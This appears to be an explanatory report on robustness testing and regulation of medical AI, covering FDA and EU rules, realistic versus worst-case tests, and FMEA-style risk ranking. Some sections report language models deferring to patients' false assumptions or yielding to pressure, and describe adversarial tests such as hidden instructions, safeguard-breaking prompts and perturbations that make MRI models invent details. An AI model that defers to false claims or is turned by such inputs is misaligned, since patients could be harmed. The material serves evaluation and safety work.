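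The choice of measure depends on who makes the decision. The FDA may judge an autonomous device mainly by whether its output is correct, and a tool that assists a clinician by whether the clinician does better with it than without it. Suppose a robustness test shows that motion artefacts make the copilot miss twice as many tumours. The team's performance hardly changes if radiologists notice nearly all of the extra omissions, but it could fall sharply if they have come to rely on the drafts. A test of the copilot alone would not distinguish the two cases.

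Companies choose their own success criteria and sample sizes, but they should fix the criteria before the study, justify them clinically, and show that the sample is large enough. The FDA also recommends keeping test data hidden from the developers and recording any difference between the tested version and the released one. For cybersecurity, it asks at minimum for tests with malformed inputs and for penetration tests, in which testers try to break into the system.

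According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, manufacturers' associations asked for the draft's recommendations to vary with the type of device, because it concentrates on complex systems and neglects simpler ones.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither policy nor draft guidance, and the FDA did not address whether its existing powers cover the paper's ideas.

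The paper assesses a function's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: information that does not direct action, information that does, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. In FDA examples reported by Innolitics, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department is high-risk, although both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower-risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

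Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes the framework as applying to each function separately, so one product can occupy several positions in it. The pharmacy chatbot might explain how to store tablets, recommend a painkiller and submit a medication request. A wrong answer about storage will rarely hurt anyone, but a painkiller recommended to a patient on warfarin could cause a serious bleed. The developer would then need much stronger evidence for the entry on drug interactions than for general product questions.

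Hall Render notes that advice can direct action without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change that. It also notes that a conversation can begin with general information and drift towards instructions, so a test of single answers may put the chatbot too low on the first axis. For tools that decide whether a patient needs more care, it reports that the FDA is considering the harm from referring too many patients as well as too few. The control conversations in the pharmacy test already check for needless referrals.

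The FDA is considering a *competency-based approach* to evaluating devices before sale, modelled on how medicine trains and licenses clinicians. No exam covers every patient a doctor will meet, so candidates sit exams on core skills and then practise under supervision. Similarly, a device would be benchmarked first and then undergo clinical confirmation. Both steps would test the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and interface, rather than the foundation model alone.

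Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, from which a developer would choose according to intended use and risk. Three concern safety, four clinical proficiency, two generalisability, and one agents. The robustness element covers repeated runs, paraphrases, input order and long conversations. Another covers subgroups, including people with different dialects and levels of literacy. The examples fit the pharmacy chatbot well but the MRI copilot less well, because none involves a new scanner or a patient who moves.

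Clinical confirmation could take five forms, from the least to the most demanding:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it silently alongside normal care
- having trained actors play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- conducting a prospective study

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study.

Regulators have not settled how well a device must perform. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is asking what a device should be compared with. The options listed are an expert panel, clinicians in ordinary practice, and the care a patient would get without the device. Suppose an expert panel catches 99% of drug interactions, a typical pharmacist catches 90%, and patients choosing medicines off the shelf by themselves catch 30%. A chatbot that catches 93% would fail the first comparison and pass the other two.

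The FDA is also asking how to set sample sizes. A developer would need 2,691 conversations to test a chatbot that takes no actions against a 1% failure limit on each of the nine elements that could apply to it, with no failures allowed in the test. Experts would need about 224 hours to judge them at five minutes each. The paper allows another language model to judge the conversations if it is independent of both the company and the model's developer.

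According to Lenz, acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, the documented requirements that a device must meet, but the FDA does not discuss how to write these for a system with such varied outputs. Lenz thinks this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and assessment. A robustness specification is one way to answer it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA does not say how much scrutiny devices in each region of the grid would receive, or how the grid relates to the three existing device risk classes.

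The table compares what the instruments fix for each part of a specification.

| Part | EU AI Act | FDA draft guidance | FDA discussion paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | None (draft recommendations) | None (questions for comment) |
| Scope | Errors, faults and manipulation, within intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Intended-use population, listed subgroups, foreseeable changes | Up to ten elements, chosen by intended use and risk |
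| Measure | Developer chooses | Developer chooses, to match the study's aim | Developer chooses; comparator undecided |
| Threshold | Developer sets in advance | Developer sets in advance and justifies clinically | Developer would set in advance |
| Sample size | No figure | Developer justifies statistically | Undecided |

### Disagreements over the discussion paper

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice conflicts. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but objects that they give companies and reviewers no consistent way to place a device. It wants objective criteria with worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually. It warns that sharp boundaries may lead manufacturers to design products to fall just inside a lower category.

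The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. It gives the example of a tool that collects information for a later appointment, which is much safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. The FDA is concerned that patients often cannot check an output. The two points are compatible if the assessment considers what happens after the output. The pharmacy chatbot is risky because nobody qualified sees its advice before the patient acts on it.

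Another dispute concerns the idea of competency. The Chamber thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks under defined conditions of use, with a statement of where the system is unreliable. This is close to a robustness specification. Innolitics would welcome a common exam because reviewers could compare scores across products. But the questions may leak into a model's training data, which is one of the weaknesses the FDA acknowledges in public benchmarks, and a common exam cannot cover one pharmacy's stock or one hospital's scanners. A shared core with tests added for each intended use would keep some comparability and still account for local conditions.

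The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, argues strongly for this trade because a study before launch captures one version of a product and one population. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring can be slow to reveal rare failures. If a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month and 1% are unsafe, it produces about 100 unsafe conversations a month. Clinicians who review 100 conversations at random each month would see none of the unsafe ones in more than a third of months.

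*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups have lobbied for technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is a good argument for tests that need access to the model or thousands of cases, but a weaker one for tests of local conditions, which the hospital knows better than the developer does.

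Some lawyers doubt that the FDA is legally allowed to regulate in this way. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports questions about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance documents followed years later.

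## Clinically realistic tests and worst-case tests

Xian and colleagues distinguish two ways to produce test cases once a team has chosen which conditions to test. A *threat-based test* looks for an input that makes the system fail, within a set mathematical distance of an original input. A *priority-based test* applies changes that people expect to see in the clinic, such as typing errors or scanner artefacts. The two methods produce some of the same cases, but each finds failures that the other misses.

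### What each method can reach

For text, the distance can be the *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. For images, it can be the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between matching pixels. The table shows an invented example of each. The limit is two edits for a drug name, and a Euclidean distance of 8 for a scan of 512 by 512 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1.

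| Change | Distance | Within the limit? | Expected in the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warfarin" becomes "warfarn" | 1 edit | Yes | Yes |
| "warfarin" becomes "wxrfqrin" | 2 edits | Yes | No |
| "warfarin" becomes "coumadin", a brand name | 5 edits | No | Yes |
| Random noise of about 1% in each pixel | About 5 | Yes | Yes |
| A faint pattern computed to mislead this model | Up to 8 | Yes | No |
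| The whole scan is 5% brighter | 25.6 | No | Yes |

Raising the limit to five edits would let in the brand name, but also about 575 million other eight-letter strings, counting substitutions alone. Xian and colleagues point out that searching within a distance limit does not guarantee realistic cases in practice. They would test typos and distracting medical terms before random strings.

A short distance doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. Hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, is three edits from hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors* (Karet, 2023) examines pairs of similar names that have led to real mix-ups. Either method could swap two such names. But threat-based tests usually assume that the correct answer stays the same within the limit, so a chatbot would score better if it overlooked the change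 of drug.

### Whether worst-case failures predict ordinary ones

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a COVID-19 image classifier that fails when a worst-case search changes each pixel by at most 2.1% of the brightness range. Scanner calibration and image compression cause changes of similar size, and the study concludes that clinical systems may already be at risk in routine use.

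That conclusion doesn't follow from size alone, because the pattern of the change matters too. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 262,144 pixels by a positive or negative weight of the same size and adds the results. If every pixel changes in the direction that lowers the total, the small effects add up, but if the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically moves only 1/512 as far. Real networks are more complicated, but this is why a model can work well despite a lot of scanner noise and still fail on a much fainter pattern.

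Training a model to resist worst-case changes can also make it more robust to ordinary corruptions such as blur and compression. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained standard and resistant classifiers on five datasets of small medical images. A search for worst-case changes reduced the standard models' accuracy to almost zero on all five. The resistant models were less accurate on clean images, but did better under ordinary corruptions on four of the five datasets. On retinal scans, corruption reduced the standard model's accuracy from 83% to 28%, barely above chance, and the resistant model's from 73% to 61%.

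So worst-case training can help with everyday problems. The worst-case score was less useful because it was near zero on every dataset and could not show where ordinary blur would do the most damage. Different models can also do best on the two kinds of test. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), one of four models had the best average rank under ordinary corruptions but did not lead as clearly under worst-case changes. A hospital concerned about blur should therefore test models on blurred scans.

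Realistic tests can also be uninformative if they are too easy. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) tested several language models on questions about drug labels and clinical trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, typing errors changed the scores of GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash by at most 0.01, while paraphrases changed them by up to 0.085. A team with time for only one of these tests would learn more from paraphrases.

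### The clinical plausibility review

Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, examined how often researchers test language models on realistic inputs. They screened 5,331 records published from January 2023 to September 2025 and kept 33 studies. Two physicians then judged whether a practising clinician could plausibly put each study's questions or tasks to a model in routine work. They considered the intent and form of each question, but allowed it to contain wrong information, since real clinical information is often wrong.

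They judged 11 studies plausible, 19 implausible and three mixed. One of the mixed studies, *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, uses questions written in lay language, with typing errors, or in Spanish and Chinese, but also deliberately tries to break the model's safeguards. Having experts on the team did not ensure realism, as only eight of the 19 studies that involved experts were plausible.

Chang and colleagues sorted the 19 implausible studies into three groups.

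| Problem | Studies | Rule | What the rule still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misrepresentation | 15 | The main change requires an intent to deceive, such as a hidden instruction or a demand to defend a wrong answer | Errors from poor recall, handovers or incomplete notes, when the user wants clarification |
| Workflow violation | 3 | The input has a form that would not occur in clinical communication | Missing information written as "unknown" or "not documented" |
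| Attribute mutation | 1 | The tester swaps a basic patient attribute, such as sex, without a clinical reason | A correction or update that makes sense in the patient's history |

Some of the classifications are debatable. The 15 studies classified as intentional misrepresentation include one that added small talk to medical questions, one on cognitive biases and one on distracting information. Patients can make small talk and clinicians can be biased without meaning to deceive anyone. Counting these three studies as plausible would change the totals to 14 plausible and 16 implausible, and misrepresentation would still account for 12 of the 16. The main finding still holds, but the exact split depends on judgement. Chang and colleagues call their classification preliminary and acknowledge that their team consisted mainly of medical professionals.

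### Missing values

Suppose a tester wants to know how well a model performs without a patient's potassium result. The tester could replace the number with "not documented" or with an artificial mask token, a marker that programmers use for hidden text. The review's rule allows the phrase but not the token. This is sensible, because a model that fails on the token may be reacting to an unfamiliar symbol and might handle a real gap in the record well.

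The rule leaves out a common third form, in which the record doesn't mention the test. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) compared leaving out missing tests with marking them "Not measured" when language models estimated the risk of death for 500 coronary care patients. A missing test can be informative because doctors tend to order a lactate test, for example, when they suspect sepsis or poor blood flow. The models did not use such gaps unless the researchers told them how.

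A realistic test case needs a plausible pattern of missing information as well as realistic wording. If a tester deletes the lactate result of a patient with obvious sepsis and writes "not measured", the phrase is normal but the record is odd, because a doctor would almost certainly have ordered the test. *MedClarify* (2026) removed whole categories of information from patient cases, such as all laboratory tests or all imaging, and diagnostic accuracy fell. A case with no laboratory results is realistic at a first appointment but much less so after three days in intensive care. The specification should therefore state which information is likely to be missing, for which patients and at what stage of care.

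### Patients who repeat misinformation

The review's rule on false information depends on intent. It treats a prompt as plausible if it comes from a patient who misremembers a dose and wants to check it, but not if it was written to force the model to accept a falsehood. Many sincere patients, however, don't ask for clarification, because they don't suspect they are wrong.

*MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,103 questions from a Reddit medical forum, each containing a false assumption that clinicians had corrected. In an example modelled on such posts, a woman with diabetes has a red, injured toe and asks how to take out a splinter. She needs to see a doctor urgently, and instructions for removing the splinter herself could harm her.

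The researchers gave 100 of the real questions to five models. GPT-5 challenged at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers, but 73% still supplied what the patient had asked for. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 78% and 60%. Even when the researchers listed the false assumptions for Opus 4.5, it went along with them in 33% of cases. A test oracle that only checked for a correction would have missed most of these failures. Both models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but a test of any model needs both measures.

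Other cases are harder to classify. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a simulated user disputes the model's answer by repeating a false claim. In some versions the user just expresses doubt, and in others they cite an invented study or guidelines. This looks like intentional misrepresentation because the tester fabricated the source, but a patient could cite the same non-existent study in good faith after reading about it on social media. Similarly, the review classed *When helpfulness backfires* as misrepresentation, but its requests wrongly treat a medicine's brand name and generic name as different drugs, a mistake that patients make honestly.

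A chatbot receives the same words whether the sender is lying or mistaken, so the tester's intent is a poor guide to whether a test case is realistic. A better criterion is whether one of the system's expected users could send the message. A message citing an invented study therefore belongs among the priority-based tests for a public pharmacy chatbot, but probably not for a copilot that only radiologists use. An instruction hidden inside an image is a manipulation test for both systems, because no honest user would put one there.

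### Changing only the patient's sex

Chang and colleagues classed only one study as attribute mutation. In that study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a language model swap only the gender in each patient description. Four language models and a group of medical students then decided whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed tests or a referral. The models' decisions changed more than the students' did.

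One objection to this edit is that no clinician would make it. A stronger objection is that changing one word can change the medical facts. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL is normal for a woman but counts as anaemia in a man, so a model that responds differently to the two records may be right. Testers can partly avoid this problem by leaving out such cases. Gourabathina and colleagues removed sex-specific conditions, and *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, excluded pregnancy-related presentations and complaints such as prostate or ovarian problems.

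The model, however, receives two separate records, one about a man and one about a woman, and either could describe a real patient. The pair is meant to isolate a single cause, because real male and female patients also differ in age, illness and history, any of which could explain a gap between their results. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses the same logic when it adds one phrase about a patient's background and leaves the symptoms and vital signs unchanged.

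The bias under test is also realistic. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an emergency-department study in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. A model trained on such records could have learned the same pattern.

A bigger problem is that the edit may not fully isolate the cause. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. Most of the apparent effect of gender could therefore be a reaction to any change in wording.

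They propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that alters about the same amount of text, because longer edits change more answers. When they did this with the MedPerturb data and two Llama models, only five of 120 tests were significant, and none of those involved gender. The method can detect strong effects: when they asked "Is this patient male?" after the gender swap, the smaller model changed its answer 87% of the time. But their medical datasets were small, and a paraphrase can alter the meaning slightly, so they could have missed a real but modest gender effect.

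The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose changing the patient from a man to a woman alters 150 of 1,000 triage decisions. If 75 become more urgent and 75 less urgent, the model is unstable but doesn't favour either sex overall. If 140 become less urgent, the model is giving women lower priority. The share of changed decisions is 15% in both cases, so testers should also report the net shift.

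Young and Matthews used many of these safeguards in a test of pain treatment. They varied race and sex, used two names per group where names signalled identity, and measured how often each model changed its answer when given the same input again. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons between patient groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Ratings of pain severity were equivalent across groups to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids was weaker, and the first of their two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings made far more difference than the patient's group. Depending on that choice, the same reference patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

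The sex-only edit is therefore a good test of whether sex itself affects the output, provided that the tester excludes cases where sex should affect it and compares the result with a matched paraphrase. It cannot show how well a system performs for women in general, which requires records from real women. Women may describe a heart attack differently from men, for instance, and a man's record with one word changed will not contain those descriptions.

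### The case for worst-case tests

Realistic tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, a random sample of 299 conversations, the same size as the pharmacy test's sample, has only about a 3% chance of including such a case. A threat-based search targets failures directly and may find one much sooner.

A list of common artefacts would not lead anyone to look for some of these failures. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) studied models that turn raw scanner data into images, looking for tiny changes to the input that would make a specific detail appear in the image although it was not in the patient. A radiologist might treat such a detail as real, because the rest of the scan could look normal.

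The other argument for worst-case tests is that someone may deliberately manipulate a system. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist this. Someone who wants a system to fail can search for an input that works and use it repeatedly, so its rarity in ordinary use offers no protection. Agents that read letters and messages from outside the hospital are more exposed than a scanner tool that receives images only from the hospital's own machines.

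Worst-case tests can also save experts' time. If a change to an image is too faint to alter the diagnosis, the original label still applies, so a computer can score the result, though free-text answers usually still need a judge.

Chang and colleagues reply that such tests "address a different question" from clinically realistic ones. A worst-case search can show that a failure exists, but it does not estimate how many patients the failure will affect. A search that finds no failure is limited evidence of robustness, because it may have missed one or the failure may lie outside the distance limit, as the 5% brighter scan in the first table would.

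For this reason, Chang and colleagues want developers to use both kinds of test. A team should report the results separately, because averaging a 95% pass rate on realistic conversations with a 40% pass rate on manipulated ones gives 67.5%, which measures neither ordinary patients' risk nor the system's resistance to attack. When a worst-case search finds a failure, clinicians can check whether anything similar could happen by accident. Xian and colleagues note that an accidental text deletion or image crop can have the same effect as an attack. If clinicians find an everyday cause like these, the team can add it to the specification as a priority scenario.

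## Ranking tests by clinical risk

A thorough test of one entry in the pharmacy chatbot's specification would take experts about 58 hours, and the specification has nine entries. A team that can't test them all has to decide which to test first. Medical device manufacturers already rank problems by risk, and a testing team can borrow their definitions and scoring methods, although some of the methods have known flaws.

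### How medical device practice defines risk

ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Manufacturers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard contains none. ISO (2026) notes in draft guidance on machine learning that general AI standards define risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which could include a delayed product launch.

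The medical definition of risk uses the probability of harm, which is usually much lower than the probability of a wrong output. In its guidance on applying the standard, ISO (2020) explains that a fault can start a chain of events without leading to harm. Suppose the chatbot overlooks warfarin in 5% of the conversations in which patients who take it ask for ibuprofen. If half of those patients then take the ibuprofen, and 2% of those who take it have a serious bleed, harm follows one in 2,000 such conversations.

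These probabilities are hard to estimate for software. A chatbot that fails whenever a patient uses a particular brand name has what ISO calls a systematic fault, which stays hidden until a certain combination of inputs triggers it. Experts have not agreed on how to estimate the likelihood of such faults, so ISO advises manufacturers to concentrate on preventing them. Where manufacturers can't estimate the probability of harm, they may judge risk by severity alone. A testing team can sometimes estimate it by sampling conversations in the proportions it expects in use and counting how many go wrong.

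*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which hospitals adopted from the aerospace and car industries, adds a third factor, detectability. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000.

Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, applied the method to a model that finds lesions in scans for a physician to interpret. They considered three causes of a wrong prediction:

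| Cause | Occurrence | Severity | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Model not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Detectability accounts for much of the gap. Staff notice a hardware failure almost at once, but when a model misses a tumour, the result may look like a healthy scan. If the third failure were as easy to notice as the first, it would score 24. Mercolli and colleagues therefore suggest safeguards such as having a second clinician sign off decisions. A patient who uses the pharmacy chatbot alone has no such safeguard.

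### A worked example

The following numbers for the pharmacy chatbot are invented. Each score is the share of conversations an entry affects, multiplied by a plausible failure rate and a severity weight.

| Entry | Share of use | Failure rate | Severity weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 0.04 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Typing errors | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Non-existent drugs | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.04 |

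In 1,000 conversations, the chatbot would fail on two drug interactions, eight messages with typing errors and two requests for drugs that don't exist. Typing errors cause the most failures, but most of those failures only make the patient repeat a question. A missed interaction can cause a serious bleed, so tests for interactions rank first. The score leaves out detectability, which the team could include by multiplying each score by the share of failures that nobody catches in time.

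A second pharmacist might argue that most missed interactions do little harm, and cut their weight from 100 to 10. Missed interactions would then score 0.02 and drop from first place to last, although the chatbot and its patients have not changed.

Interactions stay first as long as their weight is above 20, so the pharmacists don't have to agree on an exact weight. They only have to agree that a missed interaction is more than four times as bad as a typical typing failure, and worse than a failure on a non-existent drug.

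An average weight can also hide the worst cases within an entry. A misspelt "warfarin" is much more dangerous than a misspelt "plaster". The team should therefore score typing errors in conversations about drug interactions separately. If typing errors are as common in these conversations as elsewhere, the combination occurs in 16 of every 1,000 conversations.

### Why multiplying ranks is unsound

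The second pharmacist's weight of 10 for interactions changed the order of severity as well as the numbers, because it put interactions below non-existent drugs. But the ranking of tests can change even when everyone agrees on the order of severity. Suppose the team uses severity ranks as weights, with 3 for interactions, 2 for non-existent drugs and 1 for typing errors. Typing errors then come first with a score of 0.008, followed by interactions at 0.006 and non-existent drugs at 0.004.

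Ranks show only which harm is worse, so multiplying them wrongly assumes that a 3 is three times as bad as a 1. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) make this objection to the risk priority number in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, drawing on earlier criticism from engineering. In one of their examples, two failures both score 192. The first has a severity of 3 and scores 8 for both probability and detectability, so one more point of severity adds 64. The second has a severity of 8, a probability of 3 and a detectability of 8, so one more point of severity adds only 24.

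Very different failures can also get the same number. Only 120 of the values from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and some, including the value 120, come from 24 different combinations of scores. For example, with a detectability score of 6, a catastrophic but rare failure (severity 10, probability 2) and an almost harmless but frequent one (severity 2, probability 10) both get 120.

The probability scale adds further distortion. In the version that Mercolli and colleagues use, a failure scores 1 if it occurs less than 0.01% of the time and 10 if it occurs more than 5% of the time. A more than 500-fold difference in frequency therefore becomes a tenfold difference in the final number.

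The pharmacy score has less of this problem because two of its three factors are proportions, so a share of 0.40 is ten times a share of 0.04. Only the severity weight needs a separate justification, and the team can get one by asking pharmacists how many typical typing failures would be as bad as one missed interaction. An answer of 20 supports a weight of 100 for the missed interaction and 5 for the typing failure. Pharmacists will disagree, so the team should recalculate the ranking with the lowest and highest answers to see whether the order changes.

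### Severity tiers

A team can avoid the multiplication by sorting entries into tiers by the worst harm they could plausibly cause, and testing the top tier first even if its failures are rare. For the chatbot, the top tier might contain drug interactions, dose limits and requests for prescription drugs. Wrong information about stock would go in the bottom tier. The team would use frequency only to order entries within a tier.

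The software standard IEC 62304 uses a similar approach. According to *Software Safety Classes (IEC 62304) versus Levels of Concern (FDA)*, a guide by the consultancy Johner Institute, a product's class depends on the severity of the potential harm, not its probability. The class determines how much documentation and testing the manufacturer must do. Johner Institute also reports that software the manufacturer has not classified goes into the highest of the three classes, and that a 2026 draft would reduce the three to two.

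Tiers suit systems whose failure rates nobody knows yet. They also protect patients with unusual needs. If the team ranked only by expected harm, a test involving an uncommon medicine might always come last, because few users would benefit from it.

Ranking by tiers delays the testing of common problems. If one conversation in 100,000 involved an uncommon medicine with a deadly interaction, and the chatbot failed in 5% of those, a service with 120,000 conversations a year would have one such failure about every 17 years. At the rates in the worked example, the same service would have 960 typing failures every year, but the deadly interaction would still be tested first. If five of the nine entries were in the top tier and each needed 698 conversations, experts would spend about 290 hours before they reached the second tier.

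The top tier can also grow too large, because almost any failure could lead to a death in some imaginable chain of events. Shebl and colleagues saw a related tendency when two hospital teams analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams rated the severity of most failures between 5 and 7, but staff who reported similar real incidents had recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams sometimes assumed the worst. Requiring a written, plausible chain of events for every top-tier entry would help to keep the tier small.

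For a new chatbot that patients use alone, starting with tiers is safer because any score would rely on failure rates that are mostly guesses. Scores become more useful as the team collects data, especially for ordering the entries within a tier.

### Published frameworks

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the risks of language models into six categories and matches each with types of test. The pharmacy examples in the table are invented.

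| Risk | Main tests | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with answers from experts or official documents | Wrong maximum dose |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests the system must refuse | A diagnosis of chest pain |
| Privacy and security | Planted fake identities, hidden instructions | Another patient's order revealed |
| Bias and unfairness | Pairs of prompts that differ in one characteristic | Vaguer advice for older patients |
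| Instability under change | A fixed suite, rerun after updates | No warfarin warning after a model update |
| Adversarial misuse | Deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards | A prescription drug supplied after pressure |

Zhou also assigns the tests to three layers of the product. The guardrail layer blocks forbidden inputs and outputs, the orchestration layer writes the prompts and retrieves documents, and the system layer controls what users see and what the software logs. This helps developers decide which layer to repair. For example, if the chatbot omits a warning because it never retrieved the drug's label, a stricter output filter will not supply the missing information.

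The six categories are not listed in order of priority. Zhou recommends extensive tests for behaviour with serious consequences, such as guidance that affects clinical work, and lighter tests for features that only rephrase documentation. The amount of testing also depends on the size of the change. A switch to another company's model might require the full suite, while a small edit to a prompt might need only part of it.

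Zhou's case study covers an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform. Zhou gives examples of failures, such as instructions that mix old and current workflows, but doesn't report how many failures this ranking found that another would have missed. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations, and that it sets no metrics or thresholds.

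Other frameworks rank by autonomy, which is also one of the FDA's two proposed axes. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, use four levels:

- **L0:** explains medical topics without personal advice
- **L1:** extracts and summarises information
- **L2:** makes recommendations
- **L3:** plans and prepares actions for a human to approve

The pharmacy chatbot would be at L0 when it explains what ibuprofen is and at L2 when it recommends ibuprofen to a particular patient. If it drafted a medication request for a pharmacist to approve, it would be at L3. Each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it, so a test of the drafted request must also check the facts behind it. Ye and colleagues match existing benchmarks and measures to the levels, but their survey doesn't test whether this order uncovers more serious failures. Ranking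 by autonomy also can't separate drug interactions from typing errors, because both affect recommendations and so would be at L2.

Official guidance is less helpful for language models. The final machine-learning guidance, which ISO (2026) published in June, excludes language models and generative AI. It does include a six-level autonomy scale, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). NSF finds the guidance's table of hazards useful but objects that it rarely explains how to measure them. NSF also finds the exclusion hard to apply to hybrid products, such as a language model that a manufacturer restricts to choosing from fixed labels.

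The MedJUDGE framework applies risk tiers to the test oracle, which here is a language model that judges outputs. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 studies in which language models graded health-related outputs, and proposes three tiers for such judges. Tier A covers research and education, tier B covers work that a human must verify before clinical use, and tier C covers judgements that may directly influence care. The proposed maximum error rate for a complete system of judges is 30% in tier A, 10% in tier B and 5% in tier C.

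Within the tiers, Li and colleagues prioritise safety tests by three criteria: how much harm an error could do, how hard it is to detect, and whether later training or other models could amplify it. The first two resemble the severity and detectability scores in FMEA. One high-priority test checks whether a judge can distinguish a minor error from a life-threatening one. None of the 49 studies included this test, and only one included a test for demographic bias.

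This shows that researchers have neglected important tests, but it doesn't show that the proposed order finds more serious failures than another would. Li and colleagues describe their thresholds as starting points that still need calibration. The tiers may also underrate the risk posed by some judges. A judge that grades the pharmacy chatbot before release might go in tier A because no patient's care depends directly on its scores, but a lenient judge could let an unsafe chatbot through.

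### Where the inputs come from

Since none of these frameworks has been compared with a simpler order, the best evidence on risk ranking comes from hospitals that used FMEA for other purposes. It shows that expert teams leave out many failures, which no scoring method can then rank. Shebl and colleagues compared the two antibiotic analyses with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years, and found that the teams had not listed the type of failure involved in nine of them. Seven of the nine were omitted doses, the most frequently reported problem. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a UK centre, the local analysis did not cover 13 of 38 incidents.

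The teams also expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, but staff don't report every incident, so we can't tell from this comparison whose estimates were more accurate.

A team can estimate each input to the pharmacy score from a different source. For the share of use, it can count topics in the chatbot's logs, and Zhou recommends monitoring the mix of queries after release. Before release, the team could record what customers ask at the pharmacy counter. However, logs can't show that a patient takes warfarin if the patient never mentions it. Prescription records or a short survey of users would give a better estimate of how often that happens.

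Incident reports are more useful for identifying kinds of failure than for measuring how often they happen. Ten reports of missed interactions could come from 100 relevant conversations or from 100,000. To calculate a rate, the team needs the number of relevant conversations and some idea of how many failures go unreported. ISO's 2020 guidance recommends asking users for feedback as well as collecting complaints and adverse event reports. It also suggests looking at reports on similar devices, which is useful for a product that has no history of its own.

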